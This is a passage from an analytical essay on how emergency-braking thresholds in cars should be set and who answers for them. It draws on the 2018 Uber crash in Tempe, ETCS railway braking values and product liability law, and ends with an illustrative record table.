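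Manufacturers have an incentive to set the threshold too high, because drivers blame the car when it brakes for a shadow, but people mostly blame the driver when it fails to brake for a stopped truck. Suppose the manufacturer bears the whole loss from an unneeded override and only a tenth of the loss from a collision the car could have prevented. The cheapest threshold for the manufacturer is then c ÷ (c + 0.1eL), which raises the threshold from 0.012 to 0.11 for a parked car and from 0.0012 to 0.012 for a person. FMVSS No. 127 counters this incentive by making failures on the test track expensive, but only in the conditions it tests.

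A regulator is better placed than a carmaker to make the value judgement, because pedestrians and following drivers can comment on its proposals and vote for the government that oversees it. They have no such influence over a carmaker whose cars they did not buy. But a regulator can lack the knowledge it needs. NHTSA, for example, adopted its standard without data on false braking. Standards bodies can supply agreed methods for estimating p, h and injuries, but their members come largely from industry, and nobody elected them to weigh one person's safety against another's.

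A fleet owner knows things that the manufacturer and the regulator do not, such as what each trailer is carrying. It can enter the load data, choose the routes and supervise the operators. It also gains from every extra hour a vehicle works, so it should not be free to relax a threshold that protects other road users.

### Letting operators adjust the sensitivity

Drivers differ in how quickly they react and how much they mind needless braking, and an adjustable system lets them choose a setting that suits them. Adjustment may also stop some people from switching the system off. Suppose 10 per cent of drivers switch off a fixed system, leaving 90 per cent of its potential benefit. With an adjustable system, 2 per cent switch it off, and 30 per cent choose a later setting that prevents 80 per cent as many collisions. The total benefit rises to 0.68 + (0.30 × 0.80), or 92 per cent. If the later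 setting prevents only 70 per cent as many collisions, the total is 89 per cent, which is less than with the fixed system.

The case against letting drivers adjust the threshold is that they would be choosing for people who have not agreed to it, such as a pedestrian if the car brakes later or the driver behind if it brakes earlier. Experience also tends to mislead drivers into choosing later braking, because they notice every needless stop but may drive for decades without having the collision that a later setting would allow. The car may also keep one driver's setting when someone else borrows it.

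Warnings are the safest thing to let the driver adjust, because a false warning has little effect on anyone outside the car. For braking, a designer could let the driver's setting change only the weight w given to her own injuries, and not the weight given to other people's. Under a cruder compromise in UN Regulation No. 152, a carmaker may fit a switch that turns automatic braking off, but the system must turn itself back on the next time the driver starts the car.

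### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Uber had to decide when the system should brake hard on uncertain evidence, as the designer of an override system must, although here the system was already driving and was not overriding a human driver.

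NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the vehicle's recordings. The car was travelling at 44 to 45 mph (about 72 km/h) when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded the record of her earlier positions each time it changed the label. It therefore predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane, when she was walking across the road. It also did not assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross, although Uber's operators often met people who did.

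The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that increased by more than 5 m/s² each second. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second to give itself time to check the hazard and look for another path, or to give the operator time to take over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres.

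After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Judging roughly from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. Stopping in that distance would have required braking at about 8.4 m/s². Uber had limited braking to 7 m/s², so the collision was unavoidable under that limit. Police tests found that the car could average about 9 m/s² on that road, but brakes take a moment to reach full force, so even without the limit the car might have narrowly failed to stop in time.

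Even within Uber's limits, braking at once would have reduced the impact speed to about 50 km/h and, on Monfort and Mueller's curve, the risk of death from about a third to a tenth. After the crash, Uber let braking build up four times as fast. With that change as well, the impact speed would have been about 35 km/h and the risk about 2 per cent. Uber's rule gave this benefit no weight because it counted only collisions that the car could prevent entirely.

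The delay also did little for the operator. To stop in time from that speed at 9 m/s², she had to start braking about 1.07 seconds before the predicted impact, which was about 1.15 seconds away. That left her less than a tenth of a second to react. Unless she was already reacting, her chance of preventing the collision by braking was close to zero, yet Uber's design kept the machine from braking for a second to give her that chance.

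The Volvo had its own collision warning and AEB, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its AEB started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results may be too favourable, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the stated limit for Volvo's pedestrian braking. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the encounter on a track with a dummy, and the Volvo either avoided it or slowed considerably.

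By December 2018, Uber had changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking command took priority. The technical conflict was therefore real, but the companies solved it in nine months once they had a strong reason to.

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to begin a response that prevented the crash.

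Uber had made that inattention more likely and harder to catch. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of people in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars. Cameras faced the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018 and dismissed nine of them, so it knew about the problem. Its head of operations was also its safety manager.

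Nobody outside the company approved the one-second delay. Arizona did not require a firm to apply before testing with a person in the car, and NHTSA had no standard for such systems. NHTSA invited developers to submit voluntary safety assessments but did not evaluate them. When NTSB published its report, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California.

### Who was prosecuted

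Fortune (2019) reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme soon after the crash. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for a neighbouring county. In a letter of 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons in the letter, which came eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. Polk returned the case for further review and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

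Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). The Independent reports that Judge David Garbarino accepted the plea agreement and sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* explains that the offence could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, and raises the question of whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly.

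### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases like this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the company and its technology.

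The prosecutions fit this description well. The state charged the person in the seat, but nobody who had designed the delay, switched off the Volvo's automatic braking or removed the second operator. The operator's lack of control fits less well, because she had almost none in the last 1.2 seconds but had enough before that and did not use it. The NTSB names her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

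A defender of Elish could reply that a badly designed job makes it harder to stay attentive. The NTSB cites consistent findings that people monitor automation very poorly, and do worse as it becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. This explains why her gaze might wander better than it explains why she started streaming a television show before the car reached a public road. The idea of a moral crumple zone therefore describes how unevenly the criminal law distributed the blame, but does not show that she deserved none.

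A driver who hits a car that braked for a shadow may be a purer example, because he had no part in choosing the threshold and no warning of the stop. Police and insurers often presume that the following driver is at fault in a rear-end crash, so he may pay for it unless somebody retrieves the braking car's data.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the opposite worry, that nobody is responsible for what some machines do. Porter (2021) sets out the argument in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*. A person is usually responsible for a harm only if she had some control over what caused it and some knowledge of what might happen. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users control or foresee, so no human seems to meet these conditions.

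Most of what went wrong in Tempe was foreseeable. Engineers chose the one-second delay, the braking limits and the rule that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. Anyone testing an experimental system should expect it to misclassify some people, even if perhaps nobody could have predicted that the software would classify Herzberg as a vehicle, then a bicycle. The NTSB similarly faults Uber for not managing a limitation the company should have anticipated.

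Porter accepts that control and knowledge are sometimes missing at the moment of harm, but traces responsibility back to the people who delegated the task to the machine. These include the user who relies on it and the people who designed, limited and approved it. They deserve blame if they were negligent or if the purpose of using the machine did not justify the risk it imposed on others. In Tempe, Vasquez delegated the driving when she engaged the system, and Uber's managers delegated it when they approved the system for public roads. When the law requires AEB in every new car, the driver has hardly delegated anything, so on this view responsibility lies almost entirely with manufacturers and regulators.

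This closes the gap in principle, but in practice, if dozens of people took part in a decision, each can say that somebody else made the important part of it. Strasser (2021), in *Distributed responsibility in human–machine interactions*, notes that when one party's share of responsibility shrinks, it is often unclear who takes on the rest. Strasser explores giving some artificial agents a share, because they can surpass humans in abilities such as reaction speed. That would not help here, because a brake controller lacks the social abilities of the machines Strasser has in mind and cannot compensate a victim or explain itself to one. But Strasser also discusses the criterion that those with more influence over an outcome and more foresight should bear more responsibility, and this works well among the humans. It assigns a larger share to a designer who had months to consider the delay than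 to an operator who had a second to respond to it.

### A public value for emergency braking

European railways show that a public body can take responsibility for part of such a decision. The European Train Control System (ETCS) supervises a train's speed and applies the brakes if the driver goes too fast. According to *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2022), published by ERA, the European Union's railway agency, the system first indicates that the permitted speed is about to fall. If the driver then exceeds that speed, the system allows some extra time to slow down before it intervenes.

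ETCS calculates when to intervene from an assumed deceleration. Trains of the same type do not all brake equally well, so it reduces the nominal deceleration by a correction factor. The size of the reduction depends on how certain the railway wants to be that a train will brake at least as well as assumed. For gamma trains, which have a detailed braking model, a parameter called M_NVEBCL sets this confidence level for emergency braking on dry rails. ERA (2022) lists it among the "national values" that a user can enter in its braking calculator.

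In the ETCS specification, the parameter runs from 0, for 50 per cent confidence, to 9. From 1 upwards, the value is the number of nines in the confidence level, so 1 means 90 per cent, 2 means 99 per cent and 7 means 99.99999 per cent. At a value of 7, the brakes should fall short of the assumed deceleration about once in 10 million emergency stops on dry rails.

Greater confidence means earlier braking. A train travelling at 40 m/s with a nominal emergency deceleration of 1 m/s² would stop in 800 metres. With invented correction factors of 0.95 at level 1 and 0.75 at level 7, the system must allow 842 metres at level 1 and 1,067 at level 7. The extra 225 metres makes a collision less likely but reduces the number of trains the line can carry.

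The infrastructure manager, which runs the track, makes this choice. The *National Values Standard* from RSSB, Britain's rail safety body, describes national values as parameters that the infrastructure manager defines to meet the safety and performance needs of an area of the network. In Germany, DB InfraGO's *ETCS Nationale Werte* lists the confidence level as 7 in two sets of values and 1 in another. The permitted chance of weaker braking differs by a factor of a million between these levels. The table is public, so anyone can question the difference.

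Other organisations are responsible for the remaining parts. BSI's *Railway applications. Braking. Definition of ETCS brake curve parameters for gamma trains* specifies how to derive a train's braking parameters. In Belgium, Infrabel's *ETCS Full Supervision* (2018) makes train companies responsible for entering their own trains' data. It also has a change log with names and dates. In October 2017, for example, L. Brelot changed the value that governs when ETCS releases the emergency brake, so that newer trains would behave like older ones.

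A carmaker could object that roads are harder than railways. The railway's value covers only how well the brakes work, not whether an obstacle is real or how badly a collision would hurt someone, and a railway has far better information about its trains than a car has about the traffic around it. This is a good reason to leave p and h to the manufacturer, but a weaker reason to keep the ratio of L to c private, because that ratio does not depend on anyone's sensors.

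### What liability law does with a threshold

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules. The directive treats software as a product. An injured person, including a bystander, must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

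The rules on updates and evidence matter most for a threshold. A manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by updates under its control, or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses. A court may also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Without such rules, a pedestrian's family would have little chance of finding out what probability the car had calculated.

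In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and many states require someone who alleges a defective design to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. For a threshold, the alternative is a different number, and almost every victim can name one. A pedestrian hit by a car that estimated q at 0.001 can argue that a threshold of 0.0009 would have saved her, while a driver who ran into a car that braked needlessly at 0.02 can argue for 0.03. Both are right about their own crash, so a court can judge the threshold fairly only by considering all the situations it governs.

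A well-known American test of negligence leads to the same formula as the earlier calculation. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a person is careless if a precaution would have been less of a burden than the probability of an injury multiplied by its severity. The burden of braking is the expected loss from needless stops, (1 − q) × c, and braking removes an expected loss of q × eL. It is careless not to brake when

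(1 − q) × c < q × eL

which is the same as q > c ÷ (c + eL). A manufacturer can therefore defend a threshold in terms that American courts already use. It cannot rely only on having passed the federal tests, because federal law states that compliance with a vehicle safety standard does not exempt anyone from liability at common law.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 barely covers this case. It makes a company answerable for how an authorised vehicle drives itself, and protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for that driving. A driver whose AEB intervenes is still driving, so she gets no such protection. An operator like Vasquez would not get it either, because under the Act a vehicle is not travelling autonomously while somebody monitors it in order to intervene immediately.

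Courts may also be unable to use some of what investigators learn. US law bars the NTSB's reports from civil actions for damages, so that investigators can concentrate on preventing the next accident. A claimant has to establish the reasons for a design from other evidence, and those reasons may not have been recorded.

### A record for one threshold

The table shows one way to write them down. It covers full braking for a possible person ahead when another vehicle is close behind, and it uses the values from the earlier calculation. The names and evidence are invented.

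| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Value | Brake when q exceeds 0.012 |
| Calculation | L = 1,000, e = 0.8, c = 10 (1 for the braking car's driver, 9 for the driver behind) |
| Reasons | Harm counts equally whoever suffers it. Counting harm to the driver behind three times over would give 0.034. The approver rejected this because it would leave pedestrians to bear more of the total harm. |
| Evidence | In 2,850 recorded situations with q near 0.012, 37 led to a collision or would have done so in replay (1.3 per cent). Track tests support e. Crash data suggest that 9 per cent of needless hard stops with a vehicle close behind cause a rear-end crash. |
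| Named approvers | Values: R. Haddow, vehicle regulator. Estimates and software: M. Lindqvist, the manufacturer's chief safety engineer. |
| Affected groups | Pedestrians, including children, whom the injury data leave out. People in the braking car. People in the vehicle behind, especially motorcyclists. |
| Review trigger | An update to detection or braking, a rear-end crash after more than 18 per cent of needless stops, or two years without a review |
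| Change log | Version 1: 0.0012, without harm to the driver behind. Version 2: 0.012, with that harm included. Version 3: 0.012, with new camera software and new calibration evidence. |

The entry for reasons includes the option the approver rejected, so that later engineers do not inherit an unexplained number, as happened with the rules of TCAS. The entry for evidence gives a sample size because about 2,850 situations are enough to measure a probability of 0.012 to within 0.004. The 18 per cent trigger is twice the assumed rate of rear-end crashes. At that rate, c would be 19 and the threshold should rise to 0.023.

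Two people approve the threshold because they answer for different things. Lindqvist has to explain any errors in the car's probabilities, while Haddow answers complaints about the number of needless stops if the probabilities are right. A similar record for Uber's one-second delay would have needed a named person to vouch for the delay and evidence that an operator could do something useful in that second.

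Manufacturers have a reason not to keep such records, because a document that compares a death with 1,000 needless stops could look callous to a jury. In experiments that the economist Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors tended to set higher punitive damages for companies that had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save. A company may therefore be safer in court if it never writes the ratio down, even though its software still applies one. A regulator can weaken that incentive by requiring the record from every manufacturer and setting the ratio of L to c itself, so that no company has to defend the comparison as its own.
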